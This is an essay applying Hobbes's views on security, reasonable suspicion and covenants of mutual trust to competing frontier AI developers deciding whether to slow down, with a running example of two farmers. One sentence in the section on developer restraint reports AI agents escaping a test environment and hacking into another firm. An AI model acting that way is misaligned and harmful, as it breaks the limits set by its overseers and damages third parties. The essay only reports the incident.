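# Hobbes on conditional obligation and reasonable suspicion, applied to competing AI developers

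## Hobbes's problem and why it is raised about AI developers

A company that builds advanced AI may think it should slow down if its competitors do, but doubt that they will. It then has to decide whether that doubt excuses it from slowing down. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) worked on the general form of this problem. He asked what people owe one another when nobody can force them to keep rules or promises, and his answer depends heavily on how far each person can rely on the others.

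In 2026 many people inside the AI companies described their position in much the same way. In July, 1,224 employees of leading companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, added that no actor was willing to stop alone. According to Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the trade-off behind the petition is that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together,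 but a lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

This testimony comes from interested parties, since a company that wants to keep going can use the argument that its rivals leave it no choice. The signatories were also a small minority, about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by one count that thezvi quotes, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Still, if the pressure resembles what they describe, these companies face a choice that Hobbes analysed in some detail.

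### Hobbes and *Leviathan*

Hobbes lived through the English civil wars and wrote with them in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, he left for France in 1640 out of fear for his safety and stayed until 1651, the year he published *Leviathan*. He had already worked out much of its political argument in *The Elements of Law* (1640) and *De Cive* (1642). *Leviathan* argues that people who want peace should submit to a government with undivided and unlimited power. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reconstructs his reasoning, almost any government is better than civil war, and every government short of an absolute one tends to collapse into civil war. Few readers have liked this conclusion. The argument about trust comes earlier, in chapters 13 to 15, and one can take it seriously without wanting an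 absolute ruler.

### Two farmers and a harvest

Ann and Ben are farmers with neighbouring fields. Ann's wheat ripens this week and Ben's ripens next week. Each can bring in about two thirds of a crop alone before rain spoils the rest, but together they can save both crops whole. So they agree that Ben will help Ann this week and Ann will help Ben next week.

Suppose there is no court, constable or landlord whom both of them obey. They are then in what later writers call the state of nature, where no common power, meaning an authority able to compel all the parties, can make them keep rules or agreements. In a commonwealth, the sovereign is that power. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls this condition war, even when nobody is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War in his sense lasts as long as people are known to be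 ready to fight and there is no assurance that they won't.

Hobbes argues that people with no quarrel can still be at war. He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies, so strength alone keeps nobody safe. He then names competition, glory and distrust, which he calls "diffidence", as the main causes of conflict. Distrust matters most for this report. A farmer, Ann, may not want her neighbour Ben's land, but she cannot be sure that he doesn't want hers, and striking first may look like the safest course. The argument does not require everyone to be selfish or aggressive. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, points out that a mixed population may fall into conflict faster than a uniform one, because timid people have more to fear when some of their neighbours are greedy or proud.

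In such a condition each farmer has the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever they themselves judge necessary to preserve their lives. If Ann sincerely believes that she will starve without Ben's grain, she has a right to take it, and Ben has an equal right to stop her. There is no authority to decide whose judgment is correct. Since a person might judge almost anything necessary to survival, Hobbes concludes that everyone in the state of nature has a right to everything.

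Hobbes's solution is the laws of nature, which are rules found by reason about what preserves life. The first tells people to seek peace wherever they have hope of getting it, and lets them use the means of war where they have none. The second tells each person to be willing, when others are too, to give up the right to everything and keep only as much liberty against others as they would allow others to have against them. Applied to the farmers, this means each stops taking from the other's field on condition that the other stops too. If only Ben stops, he makes himself prey, and Hobbes thinks nobody has a duty to do that.

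Hobbes defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights. If Ann hands over a sack of grain and takes Ben's spade on the spot, they have made a contract, and neither has had to trust the other for long. In a covenant, at least one party is to perform later, and the other has to trust them meanwhile. The harvest agreement is a covenant in which Ben is the first performer, the party that must act before the other has, and Ann is the second performer.

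Ben carries most of the risk, because by Saturday Ann's wheat is in her barn, his is still in the field, and she has nothing to gain by doing the week of work she owes him. Hobbes requires a punishment greater than the defaulter's expected gain, so a local court that would fine her more than a week's labour is worth would be enough. Ben's fear would then no longer be reasonable, and he would have to go first as he had promised.

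### Three claims about doubt

Hobbes makes three claims about how doubt affects obligation. They are easy to confuse, but they apply at different stages of the farmers' dealings, and not all of them favour the person who doubts.

One concerns security, and it applies even if Ann and Ben have never promised each other anything. Hobbes holds that the laws of nature always bind in conscience, so Ben must want peace with his neighbours. But he thinks they bind in action only when Ben has sufficient security, meaning good enough grounds to expect that others will keep the same rules towards him. If Ben lives among thieves, for example, he may lock his barn and keep a cudgel by the door.

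Hobbes's claim about suspicion applies after the farmers have made their agreement but before either has started work. In the state of nature, he says, reasonable suspicion that the other party will not perform makes such a covenant void. Suppose Ben learns on Sunday night that Ann has hired herself out to someone else for the whole of next week. He may stay at home on Monday without breaking his promise, because on Hobbes's account the covenant is no longer valid.

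Now suppose that Ben heard no such rumour and has put in his week. Ann, the second performer, cannot say that she fears he will not do his part, because he has done it. Hobbes imagines an opponent, called the Foole, who argues that it can still be rational for her to stay at home if she gains by it. Hobbes replies that it is not rational, because people survive in a state of war only with the help of allies, and nobody would knowingly accept an ally who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help her.

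Doubt that the other person will do their part therefore excuses Ben on Monday morning but not Ann a week later. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. If they have agreed on nothing, only the claim about security can apply between them. An agreement would bring in the rules about covenants. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Once one party to such a framework had slowed down, the others could no longer use doubt about that party's performance to justify breaking their word.

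### Frontier developers and restraint

A frontier developer, or "developer" for short, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Hobbes wrote mostly about individuals, but he partly takes the step to companies himself. In chapter 16 he says that what he has written about covenants between individuals also holds when authorised representatives make them.

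Restraint here means any step that a developer takes for safety to its own disadvantage, such as delaying training, withholding a release or adding safeguards. Several developers have put such steps into written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's protections are too weak for the risks. Some policies now also take account of what rivals do. Developers have also held back in practice. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company paused its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another firm, Hugging Face. Lotz reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had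 delayed a training run.

These steps differ in how much they depend on others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explicitly separated them. He committed the company unilaterally to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, but left limits on the rate of AI progress to coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Admitting evaluators burdens a developer about equally whatever its competitors do, whereas how much it loses by training more slowly depends on how far they get in the meantime.

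Hobbes calls it a free gift when one party confers a benefit without agreement, hoping for friendship or some service in return. Anthropic's evaluators seem closer to a free gift than to the first half of a covenant, since no rival had promised anything in return. The recipient of a free gift owes gratitude, which for Hobbes means trying to give the donor no reasonable cause to regret it. Rivals that benefit from another developer's unprompted restraint therefore don't break a covenant, in Hobbes's sense, if they carry on as before.

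Sources disagree about how much a developer loses by going first. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. Amodei is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that good practices spread because recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", while granting that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, which seems to apply better to practices that competitors can copy easily than to delaying training for months.

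The comparison with the farmers is imperfect because acting on distrust may be more dangerous for AI developers. If Ben stays at home because he distrusts Ann, he keeps the week for himself and the only damage is two smaller harvests. A developer that presses ahead because it distrusts its rivals may add to a danger they all share. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) describes the choice as slowing down and risking falling behind, or pressing ahead and risking losing control. Hobbes's right of nature is a right to preserve oneself, and here either course might threaten the developer that takes it.

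### The two parts of the question

The first question in applying Hobbes to AI developers is whether they are in a state of nature with respect to one another. Hoekstra stresses that for Hobbes the state of nature exists wherever people lack a commonwealth, so it is not only a primitive past. It can also exist alongside commonwealths, since sovereigns are always in that condition towards each other. Hobbes's kings face one another like gladiators with weapons drawn while their subjects go about their business in peace. This makes the idea less odd than it first looks when applied to companies that have lawyers and pay taxes, some of which operate under state safety laws.

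For developers, then, the question is whether any authority can make all of them keep the restraint in question. This is harder when they are in different countries. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. Hobbes's argument also may not apply to developers because it is about violent death, and losing customers to a competitor is less serious.

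The other part of the question is how much suspicion is enough. Hobbes requires the suspicion to be reasonable, but he does not say how much is reasonable, and he adds that in the state of nature all are judges of the justness of their own fears. The developer described at the start would rather hold back if it could be confident that the others would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it the amount of doubt can decide whether a player holds back. The popular comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is little help here because in that game, played once, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so its degree of trust makes no difference to its choice. Commentators on Hobbes still disagree about which model fits his text, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes; some trace the conflict to shortsightedness or to the passions instead.

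Whether a developer has a common power above it and whether its suspicion of rivals is reasonable are separate questions. A developer might have no common power above it and still have good reason to expect restraint from its rivals, so its suspicion would not be reasonable. It might also be subject to an effective authority on some matters, such as reporting accidents, but not on the speed of training. Its doubts about rivals would then carry some weight on training speed and very little on accident reporting.

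## When the laws of nature bind in action

Hobbes made his claim about security, which applies even when no one has made a promise, in three books over eleven years. The core of the claim stayed the same, but his changes in wording affect how much it excuses.

By 1651 Hobbes had listed nineteen laws of nature. They include seeking peace, giving up the right to everything, keeping covenants, returning kindness, accommodating others, pardoning those who repent, treating others as equals and taking disputes to an arbitrator. Hobbes sums them up as not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself. Many of them require little sacrifice when others keep them too, but can be dangerous to keep when others don't.

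### From inconvenience to ruin

In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes imagines that some people keep the laws of nature and others neglect them. The keepers would be "but a prey" to the rest, with no defence against the wicked and a duty to help them. Hobbes thinks this defeats the point of the laws, which exist only to protect the people who keep them. He therefore adds a general law that governs the particular ones. Under it, people must keep them only so far as this does not, in their own judgment, expose them to "any incommodity" from their neighbours' failure to keep them. Where acting on the laws is unsafe, he says, "the will and readiness to perform is taken for the performance".

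On this version, the release is itself a law of nature, and a broad one, since an incommodity is just an inconvenience. Taken literally, the rule would let Ben stop dealing fairly with Ann as soon as he lost a sack of grain through her unfairness.

Hobbes is less generous in chapter 3 of *De Cive*, where he blames most people's failure to keep the laws on their "perverse desire of present profit". If a few humbler people kept the laws anyway, they would not be following reason and would bring on their own destruction faster. Until others practise the laws, Hobbes asks only for a "readinesse of mind" to observe them whenever doing so seems likely to serve their purpose. The law of nature always obliges in the internal court, conscience, but in the external court "onely when it may be done with safety". The test is now safety rather than convenience, and keeping the law is unsafe less often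 than it is inconvenient.

By *Leviathan* the harm Hobbes describes is "certain ruin". It would be a mistake to infer too much from this progression, because ruin is his description of an extreme case, and in chapter 17 he again says that people keep the laws of nature when they have the will to and can do it safely. Still, anyone arguing that a mere disadvantage excuses them will find more support in *The Elements of Law* (1640) than in the two later books. A developer whose restraint lost it some customers could point to an incommodity, but it would have more trouble showing that it was unsafe.

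### The passage in *Leviathan*

Near the end of chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that the laws of nature always oblige people *in foro interno* (in the inner court), meaning that they bind people "to a desire they should take place". But they do not always oblige people *in foro externo* (in the outer court), that is, to put them into practice.

Hobbes's reason is that someone who is modest, easy to deal with and true to every promise, in a time and place "where no man else should do so", would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. Hobbes objects to this because ruin is contrary to the ground of all the laws of nature, which is the preservation of life, and not because such conduct would ask too much of human nature. A rule for staying alive can't sensibly require people to get themselves killed. If everyone in Ben's valley raids barns, Ben would not promote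 peace by taking the lock off his.

In the next sentence Hobbes considers the opposite case. Someone who has "sufficient security" that others will observe the same laws towards him, but doesn't observe them himself, "seeketh not peace, but war", and therefore his own destruction by violence. Suppose Ben's valley has been quiet for years, his neighbours leave their barns open, and nobody has ever touched his grain. If Ben has plenty to eat and takes their grain anyway, he can't say he was protecting himself. He has made no covenant with them, so on Hobbes's definition he has not done them an injustice. But he has still broken the law of nature, because he has brought back the war that it requires him to get out of.

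Hobbes requires people to keep the laws of nature when they have security as strictly as he excuses them when they lack it. Both halves of the passage depend on the premise that the laws exist to preserve life, and in both he warns of destruction. Anyone who uses that premise to excuse himself from the laws among thieves must therefore keep them once the thieves reform. Hobbes did not spell this out in the corresponding passages of 1640 and 1642, although he came close. In *The Elements of Law* he writes that the sum of virtue is to be sociable with those who will be sociable and "formidable to them that will not".

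That remark also suggests that the release works person by person. In *Leviathan* what matters is security that others will keep the laws "towards him", and in the *Elements* a person is excused when others refuse to keep them "towards us". Ben's well-founded distrust of Ann therefore doesn't excuse him from keeping the laws towards a third neighbour who has always treated him fairly. AI developers cannot always show restraint towards some rivals and not others, since a company that delays a training run delays it with respect to every rival.

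Hobbes describes one case in which nobody else keeps the laws and another in which a person has good enough grounds to think that others will keep them. Most real situations lie somewhere between the two, and Hobbes gives no way in this passage to judge whether the laws bind in action there.

It is also unclear what would count as sufficient security. If only a sovereign could provide it, the duty would never apply in the state of nature, and the second half of the passage would be irrelevant to people who live there. Chapter 5 of *De Cive* gives this reading some support. Hobbes argues that people are secure only when attacking them looks too dangerous to be worth it. Two or three allies are not enough, because a few extra men on the other side would settle the fight. Even a large alliance will break up over private interests and envy unless a common fear holds it together. He concludes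 that agreement without a common power does not give the security that "the exercise of naturall justice" requires.

But this is an argument about lasting peace among a great many people and natural justice as a whole. The sentence in *Leviathan* does not mention a sovereign, and its only condition is that others will observe the same laws. In the same chapter of *De Cive*, Hobbes remarks that nations at war have usually observed some moderation, although they have no common power above them. It seems more likely that the security a person needs varies with what the law in question requires of him. Ben might need a constable before he could safely give up his cudgel, but much less before he could safely let Ann's messenger cross his field.

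### Why only preservation excuses

Hobbes derives the release from the right of nature. In chapter 1 of *De Cive*, he argues that people have a right to protect their lives, and that a right to an end is worthless without a right to the necessary means. Each person must then judge which means are necessary. If someone else claimed to judge Ben's danger for him, Ben, as that person's equal, could judge whether that claim helped to keep him alive. Each step of the argument is about staying alive, so the release gives no liberty for other purposes.

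The rule about seeking peace has the same structure. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes divides it into two branches, a law to seek peace and a right to use the means of war. He has just said that a law and a right differ as much as obligation and liberty do. So people have a duty to seek peace, and when they have no hope of obtaining it, they are permitted, but not obliged, to fight.

Hope is a lower bar than security. Ann may think there is a fair chance that Ben would agree to a truce but have no good grounds for thinking he would keep it. On Hobbes's rules, she must then seek the truce but need not act as though she already had it. A person can therefore have an adequate excuse for staying armed but none for refusing to talk. The bar is lower still in *De Cive*, where Hobbes says that reason tells us to seek peace where there is "any hopes" of it.

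Preservation also bears on whether someone may hold back alone. Hobbes says under his second law that "no man is bound to" make himself prey by giving up his rights alone. That sounds like permission to refuse, but he goes further elsewhere. He defines a law of nature as a rule that forbids people to do what destroys their own lives, and in *De Cive* he denies that the humble few who keep the laws among lawbreakers are following reason. On this evidence, he would condemn a lone act of restraint that was sure to ruin the person who made it. He does not object to restraint that brings only a bearable loss. *De Cive* allows people to take less than their equal share if they wish, and says this is sometimes a sign of modesty. A developer that slowed down alone and could bear the loss would be doing more than Hobbes requires, but he would not consider it foolish.

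### Anticipation and its limit

Hobbes permits alarming things in the name of preservation. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he says that the most reasonable way for distrustful people to secure themselves is anticipation, which means mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to endanger them. He says that this is no more than self-preservation requires. Ann may thus try to subdue Ben because of what he could do to her, even if he has done nothing yet. In his earlier books, Hobbes adds that someone who already has a weaker person in his power may demand guarantees of obedience before releasing him, since it would be absurd to turn a weak captive into a strong enemy.

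Hobbes then mentions people who enjoy the sight of their own power and pursue conquest "farther than their security requires". He does not say in chapter 13 that they do wrong, and he ends his account of war there by denying that anything in it can be unjust. But by injustice Hobbes means breach of covenant, and people who have made no covenants can still break the laws of nature. He condemns such conduct in chapter 15. The fifth law requires everyone to accommodate themselves to others, and Hobbes says that whoever fights over things he does not need "is guilty of the war that thereupon is to follow".

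Hobbes had made a similar distinction in chapter 1 of *De Cive*. He writes that everyone in the state of nature is willing to hurt others, but not everyone is equally to blame. A temperate man allows others as much as he claims for himself, and is willing to hurt them only because he has to defend himself, his liberty and his goods. Another man thinks himself superior and wants a licence to do as he pleases. Hobbes distinguishes the two by their reasons, since both may do the same thing, such as seizing a neighbour's field.

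Hobbes says that because some people conquer for pleasure, those who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by defence alone. They must also increase their power, and others ought to allow it. Suppose Ann wants only her own farm, but a conqueror lives over the hill. She may need Ben's farm as a buffer, and when she advances on it, Ben can't easily tell her from the conqueror.

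One could fairly object that a limit that depends on people's reasons is hardly a limit when each person judges his own necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly calls the right of nature limited in theory but unlimited in practice. Hobbes's own wording is sometimes looser still. In chapter 19 of the *Elements* he says that, until people have security, nothing that serves a man's "safety or commodity" is unlawful, which again permits acts done for convenience.

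Yet Hobbes added a safeguard in a note to chapter 1 of *De Cive*. If someone claims that an act is necessary to his preservation, "which yet he himself doth not confidently believe", he can break the laws of nature by doing it. Nobody else can enforce this, since nobody else can see what he believes, but it does deprive the person himself of an excuse. Ben may be wrong about the danger from Ann and still have acted within his right. But if he never believed in the danger and wanted her meadow, he acted outside his right, even if all the neighbours accept his story. The same would apply to a company that cited its rivals' recklessness when its real motive was market share.

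### Duties that hold in war

The laws discussed so far expose people to harm if they alone keep them. Hobbes treats laws that do not have this effect differently. In a note to the passage on conscience in *De Cive*, he first argues that leaving some of the laws undone for the sake of peace or self-preservation is closer to fulfilling the law of nature than to breaking it. A man who "plunders plunderers" acts fairly, and conduct that would be decent in peacetime can amount in war to betraying oneself. Hobbes then makes an exception for certain laws "whose exercise ceaseth not even in the time of War", such as those against drunkenness and cruelty. He says he cannot understand what drunkenness or cruelty could contribute to peace or to anyone's preservation.

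Hobbes defines cruelty as revenge without regard to future good. Suppose Ben burned Ann's barn. If she burns his to deter him and others from doing it again, she is looking to the future. If she burns it after he has left the valley for good, when there is nobody to correct or warn, she has satisfied her anger but is no safer. Hobbes thinks that hurting people without reason tends to lead to war. He argues earlier in the chapter that drunkenness weakens the power of reasoning, which people need to work out what the laws require. In *Leviathan* he still counts drunkenness among the things that the law of nature forbids, but leaves it off the list because it destroys individuals and has little to do with peace between them.

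These duties bind whether or not other people keep them. If Ben's neighbours are all drunk and vindictive, he has no more reason to be so himself. The release applies only where keeping a law would harm the person who keeps it.

Hobbes was less consistent about how much restraint in war this makes a duty. In all three books he describes people of former times who lived by plunder but spared their victims' lives and, in some versions, left them their oxen and tools. In the *Elements* he says that lack of security made the plunder lawful, but that the same law of nature forbade cruelty "unless fear suggested anything to the contrary". In *De Cive* he denies that the law of nature obliged the raiders to be so sparing. He says they held back for the sake of their glory and because they worried that too much cruelty would make them look afraid. In *Leviathan* he says they observed only "the laws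 of honour".

These accounts are partly compatible. A raider who kills a farmer to stop him returning with friends acts out of fear for his own life, so he is not cruel in Hobbes's sense, and sparing the farmer would go beyond his duty. A raider who kills for enjoyment does what the note in *De Cive* forbids at all times. But Hobbes does not draw this distinction when he tells the story, and the shift from law to honour looks like a real change of emphasis.

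May (2013), in *A Hobbesian Approach to Cruelty and the Rules of War*, gives the ban on cruelty great weight and argues, against centuries of interpretation, that Hobbes laid the groundwork for a moral approach to the rules of war. May acknowledges that he is moving from what Hobbes says to what a plausible Hobbesian might say, and the two are far apart. Hobbes's own texts rule out harm that serves no future good, however badly the other side behaves, but they allow much harm that does serve one.

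Hobbes gives only two examples, the laws against cruelty and drunkenness, so it isn't clear how many other laws belong with them. His reason seems to cover more. The eighth law in *Leviathan* forbids people to show hatred or contempt for one another, because such signs provoke fights. Insulting an enemy seldom makes anyone safer, so Ben could probably keep that law among thieves without becoming their prey.

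### What conscience still asks

Suppose Ben does live among raiders and is right to keep his barn locked and his cudgel ready. He must still want the laws of nature to take effect. In chapter 5 of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that a person fully satisfies the law of nature by being "prepared in mind to embrace Peace" as soon as there is a chance of it. A neighbour who takes the same precautions but would be sorry to see the raiding end does not meet this condition, though an onlooker could not tell the two men apart.

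In all three books, Hobbes says that a person can break a law that binds in conscience even by an act that agrees with it, if he thinks the act is contrary to it. Suppose Ben drives his cattle out at night to ruin Ann's meadow, but loses his way in the dark and lets them graze his own meadow instead. He has done no damage, but Hobbes would say he has broken the law because his purpose was against it. In the *Elements*, Hobbes supports this from scripture. He argues that the Pharisees were the most exact of the Jews in outward performance, so when Christ asked for a greater righteousness than theirs, he must have been asking for sincerity.

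A duty to have the right intentions may seem too easy. Hobbes agrees in *Leviathan* that it is easy, because the laws require only endeavour, and whoever endeavours to perform them fulfils them. But he specifies "an unfeigned and constant endeavour". The endeavour must be constant, so Ben can't resolve once to live in peace and then forget about it while the raiding suits him. It must also be unfeigned, so his conduct counts as evidence once conditions improve. If he has said for years that he would deal fairly as soon as it was safe, but carries on as before when it is, the natural conclusion is that he never meant it. This connects the duty in conscience with the duty in action, since someone who is really ready to act will do so when the obstacle goes.

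Rutherford reads the passage similarly. In *Hobbes on Moral Virtue and the Laws of Nature* he argues that the laws require a willingness to act when others are suitably disposed, and that in the state of nature they exist as virtues, meaning settled traits of character. He points out that in the Latin *Leviathan* Hobbes calls a breach in conscience a vice and says it is not properly a crime. Later readers disagree about whether such a requirement is a duty at all before others are suitably disposed.

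Endeavour can also include outward action. Several of the laws are about how to make peace. Hobbes argues in *De Cive* that people must guarantee the safety of those who mediate for peace, because the reason which commands an end also commands the means to it. Another law requires people to pardon a past offender who repents and gives security for the future, since refusing him would show that they did not want peace. They owe no pardon to an enemy who offers no security, because he is looking for an opportunity rather than for peace. So if Ann sends a cousin to propose a truce, Ben should let the cousin come and go unharmed. If she offers a pledge that would protect him, he should accept it, but until then he may keep his barn locked.

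## Covenants that become void on reasonable suspicion

Ben needs a special reason to withhold his labour only if he and Ann have made a covenant. Hobbes explains what counts as such a reason in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, and he had done so more briefly in *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*. All three books give much the same explanation of why performing first is dangerous, but they differ over when that danger voids the covenant.

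The rule covers only covenants of mutual trust, in which both sides still have to act. Ann and Ben are in that position on the Sunday before he starts work. The rule does not cover a sale on credit, because the seller has already performed.

### The argument in chapter 14

Hobbes begins with a covenant in which neither party performs immediately. He says that in the state of nature it is void "upon any reasonable suspicion", but that it is not void if a common power stands over both parties with "right and force sufficient to compel performance". The power must have both, so a gang that could frighten someone into keeping a covenant would not qualify if it had no right to do so, nor would a bishop in a distant town who might have the right but couldn't enforce it.

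When reasonable suspicion voids a covenant, the promiser owes nothing. But when the promised act turns out to be impossible, Hobbes still requires the promiser to give its value or, failing that, do as much as he honestly can. If Ben broke his leg on Sunday, for example, he would owe Ann a hired man in his place.

Hobbes's reason is that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition, avarice and anger unless people also fear some power that can coerce them. He allows that a few people keep their word out of pride, because they would be ashamed to need to break it. But he thinks they are too rare to count on, especially among those who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. He also expects little from oaths, and argues in *De Cive* that a plain contract obliges people as much as a sworn one and that an oath only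 adds the fear of divine punishment.

Hobbes concludes that the first performer "does but betray himself to his enemy". Once Ben has worked his week, he has nothing left to withhold. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf, 2007) quotes a passage in which David Hume later gave this reasoning to a farmer. The farmer expects no gratitude from his neighbour, so he leaves the neighbour to harvest his corn alone. The neighbour does the same, and both lose their harvests.

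Hobbes described the danger of performing first in stronger terms each time. In 1640 the first performer betrays himself to the other's "covetousness" or some other passion, and in 1642 he exposes himself to a "perverse will". In 1651 he gives himself up to an enemy, contrary to his right to defend his life and means of living. Hobbes now adds the argument that nobody can give up this right, so a promise that required Ben to do so would not bind him even if he had meant it.

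That argument works only where life or livelihood is at stake. If Ann defaults, Ben loses a week's work but can still harvest two thirds of his own crop. Unless he needs the other third to get through the winter, "betray" exaggerates the harm he has done himself.

In a commonwealth, where a court would punish Ann for defaulting, the fear "is no more reasonable" and Ben must go first. In the *Elements*, Hobbes adds that a coercive power deprives both parties of "their private judgments in this point", so Ben may no longer act on his own estimate of Ann's honesty. In his 2012 class notes for Pomona College, *Hobbes on the laws of nature*, Michael Green says the difficult part is getting from one person's promise not to attack to the other person's really feeling safe. On Green's account, that is why Hobbes thinks people need a state.

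### Old fears and new facts

Hobbes ends the passage by saying that fear invalidates such a covenant only if its cause is "something arising after the covenant made", such as a new fact or another sign that the other party does not mean to perform. He argues that whatever could not stop a man from promising should not excuse him from performing. Suppose Ben knew that Ann was greedy when they shook hands on Friday. He agreed anyway, so he can't cite her greed on Monday as a reason not to perform.

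Hobbes applies the same principle to promises made under threat. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom in exchange for his release must pay it, even though he promised out of fear. He already knew the cause of his fear when he promised, and he got his life in return.

But Hobbes's own reason for voiding covenants, the weakness of words, is not new on Monday, because Ben already knew about it on Friday. If this general distrust counts, every covenant of mutual trust in the state of nature is void from the moment people make it, and the restriction has no use. If it does not count, Ben has to go first whenever nothing has changed since Friday, although Hobbes has just called going first self-betrayal.

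The difficulty seems to have entered as Hobbes revised. In the *Elements*, he says without restriction that covenants of mutual trust between people whom nobody can compel "are of none effect". In *De Cive* they become invalid only if "there arise a just suspicion", and Hobbes adds in a note to "arise" that fear is not just unless it has a new cause. Yet he still explains the rule by the wicked disposition of most people, which everyone already knows about. In *Leviathan* he moves the requirement of a new cause from the note into the main text but keeps the old explanation.

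Chapter 15 adds to the difficulty. Pomona College's *Justice and obligation* (2013), a seminar handout that sets the conflicting texts side by side, calls one paragraph of it "a difficult passage". Hobbes writes there that covenants of mutual trust are invalid where either party fears that the other will not perform, and that nobody can remove the cause of this fear while people remain in the natural condition. He adds that covenants become valid only when there is a civil power to enforce them. A page or so later, in his reply to the Foole, he says that mutual promises without security on either side are not covenants at all. But in chapter 14 he had defined covenants to include agreements in which both parties are to perform later.

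An example from chapter 14 supports the other side. Hobbes says that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless some "new and just cause of fear" arises. Princes have no common power above them, and a peace requires each of them to go on refraining from attack, so the example is good evidence that Hobbes meant the restriction to apply in the state of nature. One could reply that the stronger prince has already performed by calling off his army, which would make this more like the ransom, but he also has to refrain from attacking in later years.

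### Attempts to reconcile the passages

The simplest solution would be that covenants of mutual trust are always void in the state of nature, and that the requirement of a new fact applies only under a government. This reading fits the *Elements* and chapter 15, but not the wording of chapter 14, which applies the requirement to "such a covenant", meaning one that suspicion can void. The reading also doesn't explain the two princes.

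Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), gives the restriction priority. He takes Hobbes to mean that an agreement holds until the other party violates it, or until a reasonable suspicion that she will violate it arises after the agreement is made. The two princes fit this reading easily, as does the word "upon", which suggests that something happens to a covenant already in force. The Latin *Leviathan* of 1668 also supports Kavka. Hobbes writes there that the covenant is invalid if a suspicion about performance should intervene, and a suspicion can only intervene between the promise and its performance.

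Kavka also explains why old fears should not count. According to Kiesselbach's *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation* (2010), Kavka thinks that Hobbes's people choose rules to live by rather than deciding each act separately, and that they put avoiding disaster first. Lecture notes from the University of Texas add that, on Kavka's reading, it may not make sense to trust one's own judgment when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor. Everyone who makes a promise already knows that people are greedy. A rule that let people out of promises for that reason would make all promises worthless, so a sensible person would not adopt it. But the concern with disaster could also favor letting people out of promises. A rule that requires Ben to go to Ann's field on Monday looks less sensible if his children will go hungry should she default.

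Kavka's reading faces two further objections. The first is that it does not account for the statement in chapter 15 that nobody can remove the cause of fear in the natural condition. The second is that Hobbes says in both *De Cive* and *Leviathan* that people are freed of their covenants in two ways, by performing them or by being forgiven by the other party. If suspicion could end a covenant that had been in force, he should have listed a third. The second objection is easier to answer, because we can treat the promise as conditional from the start. Ben promised to go first unless he got new reason to think Ann would not follow. If he gets such a reason, he needs no release, because he never promised to go first in that case.

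General distrust also matters on this conditional reading. Ben needs a new sign before he can stay at home, but a fairly small one may be enough because only Ann's word holds her to the bargain. Suppose she remarks on Sunday that she is tired of farm work. Under a government Ben could ignore this, since the court would make her come anyway. In the state of nature he has no court to rely on. This reading gives every sentence of the passage in chapter 14 a purpose. The weakness of words explains why suspicion matters so much there, and the restriction requires Ben's suspicion to rest on a new sign.

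Other proposals explain less. Seminar notes from Pomona College suggest, as a speculation, that when Hobbes calls a covenant not to defend oneself invalid, he may mean that it is too unreliable for anyone to depend on. If he meant the same about covenants of mutual trust, general distrust would make them void, because it makes promises unreliable. This would account for chapter 15. But it would not explain the restriction on what a man may offer as an excuse, since a promise that was unreliable when it was made is still unreliable if nothing has happened since.

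In *Hobbes on Submission to God*, Byron (2021) takes up the related question of why Hobbes says both that injustice is possible in the state of nature and that it isn't. He distinguishes a primary state of nature, inhabited only by atheists, from a secondary one that includes people who accept God's authority. In the secondary state, the laws of nature are God's commands to those people, so they can break them and act unjustly. This may show why Ben, if he accepts God's authority, must keep a valid covenant, but not whether a particular suspicion has made his covenant invalid.

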